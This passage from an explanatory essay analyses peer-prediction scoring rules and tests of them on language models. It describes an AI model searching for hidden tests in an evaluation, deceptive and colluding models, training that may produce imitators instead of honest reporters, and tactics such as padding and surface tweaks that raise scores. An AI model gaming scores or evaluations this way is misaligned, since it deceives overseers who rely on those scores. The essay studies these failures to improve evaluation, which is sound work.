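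1. List the possible pairs of reports from most to least probable, and keep the probabilities of the first kN² pairs.
2. Spread the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² pairs and give the rest zero. The altered distribution has at most M possible pairs, so its information can't exceed the ceiling.
3. Under both the original and the altered distribution, each pair after the first kN² has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). The chance that any of these rare pairs appears twice in N draws is therefore at most 1/(2k) under each.
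4. If no rare pair repeats, samples from the two distributions show the same pattern of repetitions. (This is exact when each report has only one possible partner, as in the example of identical reviews.)
5. A valid bound must stay below the ceiling with probability 1 − delta under the altered distribution. The principal can't tell which distribution he faces, so his bound must also stay below it under the original one, except when a rare pair repeats. Adding up the chances of failure gives delta + 1/k.

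McAllester and Stratos proved the result for Shannon's measure in 2020. Robertson and Koyejo extended it to other f-mutual information measures and reduced one part of the failure probability from 1.01/k to 1/k.

The ceiling for Shannon's measure rises by only 4.6 nats for every tenfold increase in the sample. Certifying the 27.6 nats in the example would take at least 158,000 pairs of reports. Because of this ceiling, an agent whose reports share 20 nats with her colleague's can leave out detail until they share only 13, without necessarily lowering any score that the principal can certify from 100 pairs.

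The theorem limits what any method can certify, but it does not show that an estimator of TVD-MI comes near that limit, so it does not support Robertson and Koyejo's conclusion that TVD-MI keeps "polynomial guarantees" under attack. The two honest reviewers, for example, have a TVD-MI of 0.30. If the principal fixes a critic in advance and uses 100 real and 100 shuffled pairs, all independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.17 at 95% confidence, so he could typically certify only about 0.13. He would need about 1,200 pairs of each kind to reduce the margin to 0.05.

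For long texts, TVD-MI avoids the low ceiling largely because extra detail barely changes its value. In the example of identical reviews, going from 20 nats to 13 means choosing from about 440,000 texts instead of 485 million, which lowers the TVD-MI by about two millionths of a point. If leaving out the detail saves the agent one dollar's worth of work, the principal would have to pay her about $440,000 per point to prevent it. At that rate, she would earn roughly $440,000 for each honest review.

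## Checking whether a high score means a good answer

Extra detail is worth rewarding only if the editor wants it. A good summary leaves out most of its source, and a good review doesn't list everything the reviewer noticed. Scores based on mutual information reward whatever information two reports share, whether or not it is useful. A long, cluttered answer can therefore score higher than a good one, even if everything in it is true.

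### Padding

The data processing inequality compares an agent's report with her full signal, but her natural response already omits part of that signal. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a gain from adding some of it back. It would do so only if she could compute the padded report from her natural response alone, and she can't because that response lacks the added detail.

Suppose two agents summarise the same article. Each sees two facts about it, the gist and a minor detail. Each fact has two equally likely values, and the two facts are unrelated. Readers want only the gist. The table shows the TVD-MI that both agents earn:

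| | Colleague gives the gist | Colleague gives both facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives the gist** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Agent gives both facts** | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Two summaries of the same article always agree, so a pair's score is 1 minus the rate at which their summaries of different articles agree. That rate is a half if they give only the gist, for a score of 0.50, and a quarter if both add the detail, for a score of 0.75. An agent never loses by adding the detail, and she gains if another agent adds it too. If two of three agents pad their summaries this way, they each earn 1.25 in total, while the third, who wrote the better summary, earns 1.00.

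An agent can gain by padding even if the other agent doesn't. Suppose the article has two minor details, and a natural summary gives the gist and one of them. Two agents who each pick a detail at random earn 0.75 when they pick the same one and 0.50 when they don't, for an average of 0.625. An agent who lists both details always includes the one her colleague picked, so she earns 0.75.

TVD-MI limits the reward for extra detail but still ranks padded summaries first. Each further detail that both agents mention halves the score's distance from 1, so the score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, whereas Shannon's measure rises by 0.69 each time. A word limit is only a partial remedy, because agents can still choose the most recognisable facts over the most important ones. For example, if the form has room for one fact, two agents who both report a detail with four equally likely values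 earn 0.75, compared with 0.50 if they both report the gist.

Robertson and Koyejo concede that their experiments "do not test fully adaptive overlap attacks", such as "adding as much source-specific detail as possible regardless of usefulness". They say their theory doesn't cover such attacks, which is true when an agent draws on something other than her own signal. But the padded summaries above draw only on that signal, so the theory does cover them. When the signal is an article, the truthful report under the theorem is a copy of the article, so the padded summaries count as closer to honest than the good summary does.

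### Scores by type of text

Robertson and Koyejo's published scores give some idea of what TVD-MI rewards in practice. They had GPT-4o-mini write roughly 30 versions of each text, with prompts that asked for accurate, lazy or misleading work, and included a human-written version among them. A critic then compared the versions with each other. The table gives average scores for reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and for summaries of news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection.

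| Type of text | Conference reviews | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, by GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.702 |
| Human-written | 0.818 | 0.636 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.386 |
| Altered results or facts | 0.893 | 0.371 |
| Misrepresented method | 0.758 | – |
| Invented hints of a conspiracy | – | 0.623 |

Human reviews scored lower than reviews with altered results and reviews written with little effort. The low-effort prompt asked for two or three sentences of notes per section, and a second prompt turned the notes into a full review. Even thin notes include the paper's topic, which is probably enough for a critic to tell the 100 papers apart. Once the critic can recognise the paper, a more careful reading can raise the score only a little.

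The scores separate the news summaries more clearly. Lazy summaries and those with altered facts scored far below accurate ones, but the conspiracy versions scored within 0.013 of the human summaries. The prompt for the conspiracy versions asked for an ordinary summary with "subtle hints" of hidden agendas that were not in the article, so they could keep most of the article's content.

The theory predicts this leniency. If an agent reports the gist and adds a false claim chosen by a coin toss, she still earns 0.50 because her report shares the gist with her colleague's. The score falls when she replaces a true claim with a false one, but does not necessarily fall when she only adds a false one.

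The low scores of the human texts are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the other versions, so its texts were usually compared with each other, while each human text was compared only with machine-written ones. The gap may reflect how the model tends to choose and word details. Length may also matter, because the accurate summaries averaged 106 words, 2.4 times as many as the human ones. Robertson and Koyejo report only weak correlations between score and length (below 0.4), but they didn't vary length separately. A human summary also isn't necessarily better than a machine-written one. The paper gives no margins of error for the average scores, so the difference between 0.894 and 0.901 may be noise.

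Asking a model directly which text was better did not solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini, judging with access to the article, gave the human summaries 0.234 and the conspiracy versions 0.703. TVD-MI scored the conspiracy versions slightly below the human summaries, and across all prompts it scored accurate texts higher on average.

### When the minority is right

Robertson and Koyejo write that their score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness". A reviewer who is right when the others are wrong may score higher or lower than they do, depending on whether the others make the same mistake.

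In a hypothetical example, four reviewers judge a pile of papers, half of them good. Three judge 80% of the papers correctly, and the fourth, an expert, is always right.

| | Score between two ordinary reviewers | Score between the expert and an ordinary reviewer | Total for an ordinary reviewer | Total for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewers err independently | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
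| Ordinary reviewers make the same mistakes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

The expert comes first when the reviewers' mistakes are independent, because the truth is then the only thing they have in common. She comes last when the other three are all misled by the same fashionable method, even though only her reviews are free of errors. If she can predict what the others will say, she earns 1.50 by saying the same.

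Free text lets an expert state the common opinion and then explain why it is wrong. The best possible critic would neither lower nor raise her score for the explanation, so if she is working for the score, she has no reason to find the mistake.

Scores can follow quality well when the right answer is the main thing that good agents share. Qiu and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and used one small Mistral model as the expert. The larger models received higher scores across 85 domains, and the scores rose with accuracy from domain to domain. This is encouraging for ranking models of clearly different strength, but it doesn't test the case in the second row, where several models share a mistake and another avoids it.

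### A form with fewer answers than opinions

A form with only two boxes prevents padding, but the signal still differs from the natural response. The reviewer has to decide how good a paper must be to count as "high", and the payment rule can change where she sets that threshold. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models a reviewer's impression as a real number, which she reports as "high" if it exceeds a threshold and "low" otherwise. In the paper's main example, the impression is the sum of the paper's quality, which all reviewers share, and private noise. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

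Suppose the editor awards one point for matching answers and announces a threshold of 0.1 for saying "high". A reviewer whose impression is 0.11 sees only a 48% chance that her colleague's exceeds 0.1, so she does better to say "low". As reviewers near the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises, which gives the next reviewers a reason to switch, until everyone says "low" about everything. The usual analysis misses this because it treats "high" and "low" as the signals. Averaged over all reviewers above the threshold, the chance that a colleague is also above it is 64%, and for those below, the chance that a colleague is also below is 69%. A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but even the smallest error starts a drift in one direction or the other.

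Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme for yes-or-no questions subtracts the agreement expected by chance. This prevents this collapse, but the editor can no longer choose the threshold. A reviewer exactly at the threshold must have no reason to prefer either answer, which requires that her impression not change the probability that her colleague answers "low". With normally distributed impressions, this is true only at 0, the median, so half of the papers are rated "high" whatever the editor wants.

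In the same model, 24% of impressions exceed 1, so an editor who wants "high" to mean roughly the top quarter would set the threshold at 1.

| Reviewer's threshold | Colleague's threshold | Share of papers the reviewer calls "high" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 0.11 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 42% | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.17 |

A reviewer with an impression of 1 thinks her colleague will say "high" with probability 0.34, above the usual 0.24, so she gains by saying "high" about somewhat weaker papers too. Her best reply is to lower her threshold to 0.27, as in the second row. When her colleague follows, their thresholds move towards 0, and everyone's score rises while "high" stops meaning what the editor asked for. Like padding, this is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the old and new thresholds each discard part of the same impression, and the inequality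 doesn't determine which part the reviewer should keep.

Frongillo and colleagues find the same single stable threshold in Kong's determinant mechanism, when agents apply one threshold to all their tasks, and in the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, where each agent also predicts how many others will say "high". Most of the equilibria that these mechanisms have with two signals therefore disappear when the signals are finer. Some return when impressions fall into distinct clusters. For example, with three well-separated clusters, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme has two stable thresholds, one in each gap between clusters.

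Their more robust mechanism asks for a finer report than the editor needs:

1. The editor asks for one of four grades and pays by Correlated Agreement, with a fixed rule that identical and neighbouring grades count as agreeing.
2. In the normal example, the reviewers settle on thresholds of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73 between the grades.
3. The editor converts the grades into "high" and "low" himself, at whichever of the three thresholds suits him best.

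To single out the best papers, he would count only the top grade as "high", which covers about 30% of papers, close to the quarter he wanted. He can choose between thresholds but can't set one exactly where he likes. The rule for neighbouring grades also matters. If only identical grades count, reviewers merge some of the four grades unless the variance of their private noise is at most about a quarter of the variance in quality. Frongillo and colleagues found these thresholds by simulation, mostly for normally distributed impressions, and did not test the mechanism on people. The mechanism also leaves the shared-cue problem unsolved, and they doubt that anyone can rule out strategies such as judging an essay by its first word.

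### Measurement integrity

The guarantees that make honesty the best strategy concern average payments, so an honest and careful reviewer may still be paid less than a careless one. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) ask whether the payments people actually receive reflect the quality of their reports, a property they call measurement integrity. Their test case is students who grade each other's work and receive a grade for doing so. They point out that, for a student, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as getting a B.

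The researchers simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort and leniency, but all reported honestly. The researchers measured each student's grading quality by the squared distance between her grades and the true ones. They then checked how well the payments could separate the better half of graders from the worse half, sort graders into fifths and rank them individually.

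The best performer was a crude rule that pays students for grading close to the average of a submission's four grades. Its payments tracked quality almost perfectly when there were many assignments. Most of the peer-prediction mechanisms, including a version of Correlated Agreement, did much worse.

Scarce data seems to be a large part of the reason. With eleven possible grades, two students can give 121 combinations. A class produces too few grades to estimate how often each pair of students gives each combination, so the researchers had to use one set of estimates for the whole class. Kong's determinant mechanism needs 22 shared tasks for eleven grades, and it would have paid everyone zero without major changes to the setting.

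Burrell and Schoenebeck then added to some mechanisms a statistical model of grading that estimates how lenient and how reliable each student is. This markedly improved two versions, one based on Shannon's measure and the other on the Hellinger distance, another way of comparing probability distributions. The simulated students did not follow the model exactly, but the simulation and the model both included a constant bias for each student, which probably helped.

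To test resistance to gaming, Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 100 in which 10 to 90 students used the same strategy, and recorded how many places in the ranking one more student gained by joining them. Under the crude rule, students rose by "hedging", or reporting a grade halfway between their own impression and the usual average. When most of the class gave 10 to everything, joining them moved a student well up the ranking under every rule in this comparison except the Shannon version with the grading model. Under that rule, the average gain from any of the strategies was essentially never positive.

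The researchers describe this as an apparent trade-off between measuring quality and resisting strategic reports. Part of it comes from how they define the two. They count hedging as strategic manipulation, but it makes grades more accurate by their own standard. A student who sees a 9 where the average is 7 has probably been a little generous, so reporting 8 brings her closer to the truth. With the simulation's settings, hedging cuts a student's average squared error from about 2.2 to about 1.2, so a rule that ranked graders perfectly by squared error would have to reward it. An information score would not have to, because hedging merges some neighbouring grades and so loses detail. Giving 10 to everything is a better example of a real conflict, since the teacher learns nothing from it.

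Data from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, with 49 to 94 students each, gave similar but noisier results. Rewarding closeness to the average again measured quality well but was easy to game, while the Shannon and Hellinger versions with the grading model again did relatively well at both measuring quality and resisting gaming. The comparison may overstate how well closeness to the average measures quality, because some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that used the students' own grades. A grader close to her peers would then look accurate partly because their grades helped set the standard.

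## Testing the mechanisms on language models

Scoring rules are easy to test on language models, because a researcher can prompt one model to answer carefully, lazily or deceptively and check whether the scores distinguish the answers. Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI this way, Qiu and colleagues tested their experts' forecasts, and a third group has since compared TVD-MI with a range of alternatives. The newest model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, and all the models are well behind the frontier of late 2026.

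### Telling careful answers from bad ones

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered their hypotheses. They used ten collections of texts: two of German sentences to translate, seven of documents to summarise, and one of conference papers to review. For each text they compared about 30 versions, nearly all written by GPT-4o-mini under different prompts. They classed a prompt as "good faith" if it asked for accurate work, whether in a plain or an unusual style, and as "problematic" if it asked for distortion or little effort.

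GPT-4o-mini then served as both critic and judge. As the critic, it said whether two versions seemed to come from the same source. As the judge, it picked the better of two versions, sometimes with the source text and sometimes without. Because both roles used the same model, any difference between them comes from the question and how the answers were added up. For comparison, the researchers also computed two scores from the log probabilities of Llama 3.3 70B. The first estimates Shannon information from how much one version improves the forecast of another. The second is Lu and colleagues' forecasting score.

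They report two measures of success. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The registered target was a d above 0.5 between good-faith and problematic versions. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of accurate versions scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with one accurate and one problematic version. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages below weight the ten collections equally.

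| Score | Average Cohen's d | Collections with d above 0.5 | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 5.3 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Shannon estimate | 2.0 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Lu and colleagues' score | 2.4 | 10 | 0.66 |
| Judge with the source text | 3.5 | 9 | 0.66 |
| Judge without the source text | 0.3 | 4 | – |

The judge did badly when it couldn't see the source, and on conference reviews it preferred the problematic versions (d = −1.69). For a principal who can't check anything, this judge is the right comparison. The case for the critic is weaker if the principal has the source, because the judge with the source beat both log-probability scores on average d, and beat TVD-MI on book translations and medical summaries. Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the experiment on those same two collections with Llama 3.3 70B as critic and judge, and the judge with the source won again.

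An average d of 5.3 is much larger than an AUC of 0.73 would suggest. On the Reddit posts, for example, d was 7.2 and the AUC was 0.77, but an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a d of only about 1 when two groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread. The gap is probably mostly because d compares averages over many versions of each text, in which the noise largely cancels, while the AUC compares single pairs. TVD-MI can therefore reliably show that one way of working is better than another on average, but it is often wrong about an individual answer. A journal could more safely use it to compare reviewers over a year than to decide whether to trust one review.

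It did worst on conference reviews, the task closest to the running example, with an AUC of 0.54. Both log-probability scores fell below 0.5. Robertson and Koyejo attribute this to compression, the ratio of the source's length to the answer's. They had predicted that detection would decline steadily as compression increased, but it first improved and then declined, with the best results for TVD-MI at about 11 to 1. The only evidence for the decline at high compression is the reviews, at 20 to 1. The XSum collection of news summaries has nearly the same compression, 18.5 to 1, but reached a d of 6.7, so the kind of task seems a likelier explanation than compression.

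The researchers disclose other departures from their registered plan. They expanded the study from three collections to ten, merged four categories of prompt into two after exploring the data, and added the AUC analysis. More collections make the test harder to pass by luck. The merger matters more, because some of the labels are debatable. "Good faith" includes reviews that gloss over a paper's limitations and reviews that make constant unfair comparisons, while "problematic" includes translations into words a child could understand. The AUC analysis partly avoids this problem by leaving out the stylistic versions, but it still counts the simple translations as problematic.

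### Surface changes that raise the score

To test whether the scores obey the data processing inequality in practice, Robertson and Koyejo altered the summaries of Reddit posts in four ways that didn't change their content. They used only this collection, where TVD-MI had done better by both measures than on any other collection.

| Change to the text | Change in TVD-MI score | AUC of TVD-MI | AUC of the judge with the source |
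|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Flip the case of letters at regular intervals | +0.070 | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| Remove borders and insert six-character tags | +0.077 | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| Append a row of X's | +0.029 | 0.759 | 0.649 |
| Insert three-character markers at regular intervals | +0.113 | 0.714 | 0.536 |

TVD-MI rose under every change, although the rise from the row of X's is within the 0.05 margin of error. The Shannon estimate rose by 0.21 on average and Lu and colleagues' score by 0.32. Those two scores have no upper limit, so their increases can't be compared directly with TVD-MI's.

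A reader can undo the flipped letters and delete the X's, so these changes don't alter the true TVD-MI, and the higher scores must come from the critic. A critic that judges one pair at a time can't overstate the information on average, so GPT-4o-mini was probably missing some of what the summaries shared and missed less of it after the change. The tags and markers may work differently. Robertson and Koyejo describe them as derived from the context. If that means the Reddit post, two summaries of the same post carry matching marks, which increases the information they share.

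*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on such gains, assuming that the average score is within epsilon of the true information before and after a manipulation.

1. The score of the manipulated text is at most its true information plus epsilon.
2. By the data processing inequality, that information is no higher than the original text's.
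3. The original text's information is at most its score plus epsilon.

The manipulation therefore gains at most twice epsilon. This bound also implies a minimum for the critic's error. Flipping letters gained 0.070, so, ignoring sampling error, the critic must have been off by at least 0.035 on one of the two versions. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the condition is strong, because a manipulated text may be unlike anything the critic normally handles.

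So the claim that an agent can't gain by distorting its report holds for the true information but failed here for the score the agent would receive. An agent could have gained a few hundredths of a point by running its summary through a trivial script. That is small compared with the 0.6 or 0.7 that good summaries of news scored in the same study, but it takes almost no effort.

The changes hurt TVD-MI's ranking less than its scores. Its AUC stayed above 0.70, though its Cohen's d fell by 1.5 on average. Robertson and Koyejo say that the changes reduced the judges, by contrast, to chance, but this is only partly right. The judge without the source was already at chance on this collection (d = 0.05), and the judge with the source lost much of its accuracy under two of the changes but almost none under the other two. The unbounded scores did not fare uniformly worse than TVD-MI, contrary to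 what the theory had led the researchers to expect. The d of Lu and colleagues' score fell by only 0.2, although its AUC was well below TVD-MI's throughout.

The experiment also seems to have altered all the summaries in the same way. An agent deciding whether to cheat needs to know what happens when she alters her own text and her peers leave theirs unchanged.

### A second test, with the peers left alone

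Xu and colleagues tested that case by changing one text and comparing it with an unaltered reference, such as another person's review of the same paper. Their seven datasets cover peer review, summaries and question answering. They ask three things of a score:

- It should agree with human ratings when nobody is gaming it. Four of the datasets have suitable ratings.
- It should fall when a text loses content. The researchers deleted every other sentence, for example, or had a model write a review from the abstract alone.
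- It should not rise when a text changes without gaining content. They had a model rephrase texts or make their opinions more extreme, and they also appended empty filler sentences.

In the table, a failure means that a loss of content caused no statistically significant fall in the score, or that a manipulation caused a statistically significant rise. The correlations are rank correlations, and the table gives the lowest and highest values across the four datasets.

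| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Losses of content missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Shannon estimate | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
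| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

The judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to fool. They sometimes preferred the shallow version of an answer. On medical questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers written from weak context more than a standard deviation above the originals. A stronger judge helps only a little, since the best of the four still rewarded 18 of 30 manipulations. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to fool as a judge but not as a critic for TVD-MI, which supports Robertson and Koyejo's view that the choice of question matters more than the choice of model.

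TVD-MI's zero in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because a score that barely reacts to anything will also pass the manipulation tests. TVD-MI missed 15 of the 37 losses of content. On ICLR 2026 reviews and one set of peer grades, it did not fall significantly when a model reversed the verdict and kept the rest. An editor deciding whether to accept a paper would object to that more than to anything else in the table. The pass mark is also lenient. With about 200 texts per test, a rise of a tenth of the spread in the individual changes would pass more often than not. Xu and colleagues say that noise in the critic's answers can obscure the results of such tests.

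The statement-by-statement version resolves most of these doubts, because it passed the same 30 tests and detected 34 of the 37 losses. It splits the reference into separate claims, has the critic judge whether the candidate text supports each one, and subtracts the candidate's support for claims taken from a reference about a different source. Splitting a text discards some information, but a language model judges a single claim more reliably than a long passage. The three losses it missed were all in texts that a model had written from partial context.

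None of the six manipulations adds true but useless detail, padding that raises the shared information itself. No one in the study searched for a way to raise the score, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it looked for the hidden tests in METR's evaluation. Xu and colleagues recommend that future tests include an adversary who searches for ways to raise the score.

### Weak experts and stronger participants

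In Qiu and colleagues' design, the source earns the improvement that its answer brings to an expert's forecast of the target's answer. In their experiments the answers usually ran to 300 to 1,000 words, including the reasoning, and each participant's score was its average as a source over all targets and experts. (The main algorithm, as printed, also pairs each answer with itself, which the proof leaves out. An answer always helps to predict itself, so anyone who copies the algorithm literally will reward long and unusual answers, whether they are honest or not.)

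Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy afterwards. In the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they had four copies of the original model answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and used SmolLM, an expert with only 135 million parameters, to score the results. They built 120,000 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and used direct preference optimisation to train the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

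This restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had destroyed. It also worked better than building the pairs from a judge's scores, even when the judge was a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. A model far too weak to answer the questions can thus supply a useful training signal. Qiu and colleagues also conclude that the method is robust to optimisation pressure, but their experiment applied little of it. They chose the pairs once, from answers already written, so the model could not generate new answers during training and learn from whichever scored best.

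The most surprising result was that peer prediction worked better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert. In a further set of experiments, the researchers told some participants to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores predicted which was which. Judges did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction worked even with participants more than 100 times the expert's size. The trend also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any prompt to deceive.

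Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case herself learns little from a witness, so honest and deceptive witnesses affect her forecast about equally. If she can't solve it, she depends on the witness, and a false statement makes her forecast worse. This suggests that a capable expert could be harmful, and their data support this. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

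| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The researchers point out that such correlations are always low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. This explains their size but not the negative sign. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to earn more than right ones. This may be because a capable expert already assigns the correct answer a high probability, so a correct source adds little information, while a source that makes the same mistake as the target adds a lot. A principal who switches to a better model as the expert could therefore reverse the ranking without noticing.

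The pattern is too irregular to make testing unnecessary. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B answered each question, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across domains also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where domains and models with more correct answers tended to score lower.

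### When most participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for an agent that deceives alone, and say that collusion needs further work. In an appendix, they report a first test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, in which they instructed one, two or three of the copies to deceive.

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but deception scored higher once half of the participants were deceptive. With the 360-million-parameter SmolLM as the expert, honest copies still scored higher when half were deceptive. According to the main text of the appendix, the small expert could also detect a deceptive majority, but according to the results caption, the curves disagree when three of the four participants deceive.

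The researchers also computed what each participant would have scored by switching to deception while the others stayed as they were. This comparison corresponds to the equilibrium condition, and with the small expert it favoured honesty overall in all three groups. It can give a different result from comparing participants within a group, because a deceptive participant may outscore the honest ones and still score less than it would have by being honest itself. The within-group comparison matters to a principal who ranks models, and the switching comparison matters to one who wants to know whether a model has an incentive to be honest.

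Although Qiu and colleagues discuss this test under the heading of collusion, the deceivers were not working together. Each had a separate instruction to give a wrong but convincing answer, and any similarity between their answers arose because they were the same model. Participants that agreed on a common false answer, or on a shared cue such as the length of the question, would probably be harder to catch.

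### From incentives to training

Qiu and colleagues write that their theorem gives models an incentive to converge on honest policies. They prove that an honest model among honest peers can't gain by changing its policy, but not that training will make a model honest if it starts with a different policy. The example of the two reviewers shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first, if we now suppose that the reviewers learn by trial and error.

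Let a be the chance that a reviewer says "high" about a paper she finds high, minus the chance that she says "high" about one she finds low. Then a is 1 if she is honest, 0 if she ignores the paper and −1 if she swaps the labels. Let b be the same number for her colleague. Correlated Agreement pays each of them 0.30 × a × b on average, and TVD-MI pays the absolute value of that amount.

Suppose the colleague is honest and the reviewer starts at a = −0.2, so she is wrong slightly more often than right. TVD-MI pays her 0.06. If she becomes slightly more honest, at −0.1, her pay falls to 0.03, and if she moves to −0.3, it rises to 0.09. Small steps toward higher pay therefore lead her all the way to swapped labels, even though honesty is a dominant strategy. To become honest, she would have to pass through 0, where she earns nothing.

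Correlated Agreement would lead her to be honest here, because the colleague is honest. If both are still learning, the outcome depends on where they start. When each moves in proportion to the gain, they end up honest if a + b starts positive and with both labels swapped if it starts negative. If the colleague ignores the papers, b is 0 and the reviewer earns nothing whatever she does, so she has nothing to learn from.

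Language models usually start from a good position because they have learned the ordinary meanings of words before this training begins. Qiu and colleagues found that training on peer-prediction scores hardly changed an unmodified Llama model. In the recovery experiment, three of the four participants supplying answers were honest. If half had been deceptive and the expert had been the Mistral model, most of the higher-scoring answers would have been deceptive, and the same procedure would have trained the model to deceive.

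Even when training finds a policy that earns the highest score, that policy may not be honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report what it believes about facts that its developers can't observe. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. In their example, a system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer marks its answers. It could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. The engineer makes no mistakes on simple code, so both policies earn the highest score there. The two policies give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

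Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation, for systems capable enough to choose the best policy under any change in circumstances.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every such system ends up imitating the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce either an honest one or an imitator.

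Their evaluator marks answers right or wrong, but a similar ambiguity arises when peers replace it. The reviewer who saw "high" expects her colleague to say "high" with probability 0.8, so "report what you saw" and "report what your colleague will probably say" give the same answer on every paper. No score computed from those reports can favour either policy. Suppose a system trained on these papers then has to report on the product from Miller and colleagues' example. After a poor experience, an honest system reports that it was dissatisfied, but a system that has learned to predict its peers says it was satisfied, because the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied.

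The principal could catch this by continuing to score the system on products. If the system always says it was satisfied, its answers carry no information about its peers' answers and it scores zero, so further training might correct it. This fails when the peers share a mistake. The expert reviewer who could predict the errors of three misled colleagues scored higher by repeating them than by being right, and more training would have made her better at doing so. This case is close to the first of the two theorems, with the peers as the faulty evaluator.

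The second theorem shows that training may produce an imitator, but not that it will or how often. It covers only training methods that treat equally capable systems alike, so it doesn't rule out methods that use more than a system's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but don't propose a solution. Researchers have begun to use related scores as training signals. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feng, Zhang and others that uses rewards inspired by peer prediction to train language models to reason without answer keys.

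## Choosing between peer prediction and classical truthful elicitation

Peer prediction is one of several ways to obtain honest reports. Economists call almost all of them "truthful", but the older methods often give stronger guarantees. A designer can compare two methods by asking who cannot gain by misreporting, how the other participants might behave while this remains true, what someone has to know beforehand, and what someone has to verify.

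### Checking a few of the answers

A forecaster scored against tomorrow's weather with a proper scoring rule does best by reporting honestly, whatever other forecasters do. The principal has to learn outcomes to score the reports, but he needn't learn all of them. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper when it is applied only with some probability. For example, the principal could get honest opinions on whether ten studies will replicate by repeating one of them, chosen at random.

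An editor can do the same with reviews. Suppose reading a paper costs a reviewer $10 in effort, and the editor judges 5% of the papers himself, chosen at random after the reports are in. He pays a prize if the reviewer's verdict on such a paper matches his own. If his judgement is as noisy as another reviewer's, an honest verdict matches 80% of the time and a guess 50%. Reading the paper therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by 0.05 × 0.30 × the prize, so the prize has to be about $667 to cover the $10 of effort. The editor pays an average of $27 per paper. If he checked only 1% of the papers, the prize would rise to $3,333 and the average payment would stay the same. Checking fewer papers saves him time but makes the reviewer's pay less predictable.

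The outcome also has to be known while the payment still matters. In one of Lehmann's examples, a manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The respondent gets nothing if the firm fails, so she does best by reporting no risk.

### Auctions and the revelation principle

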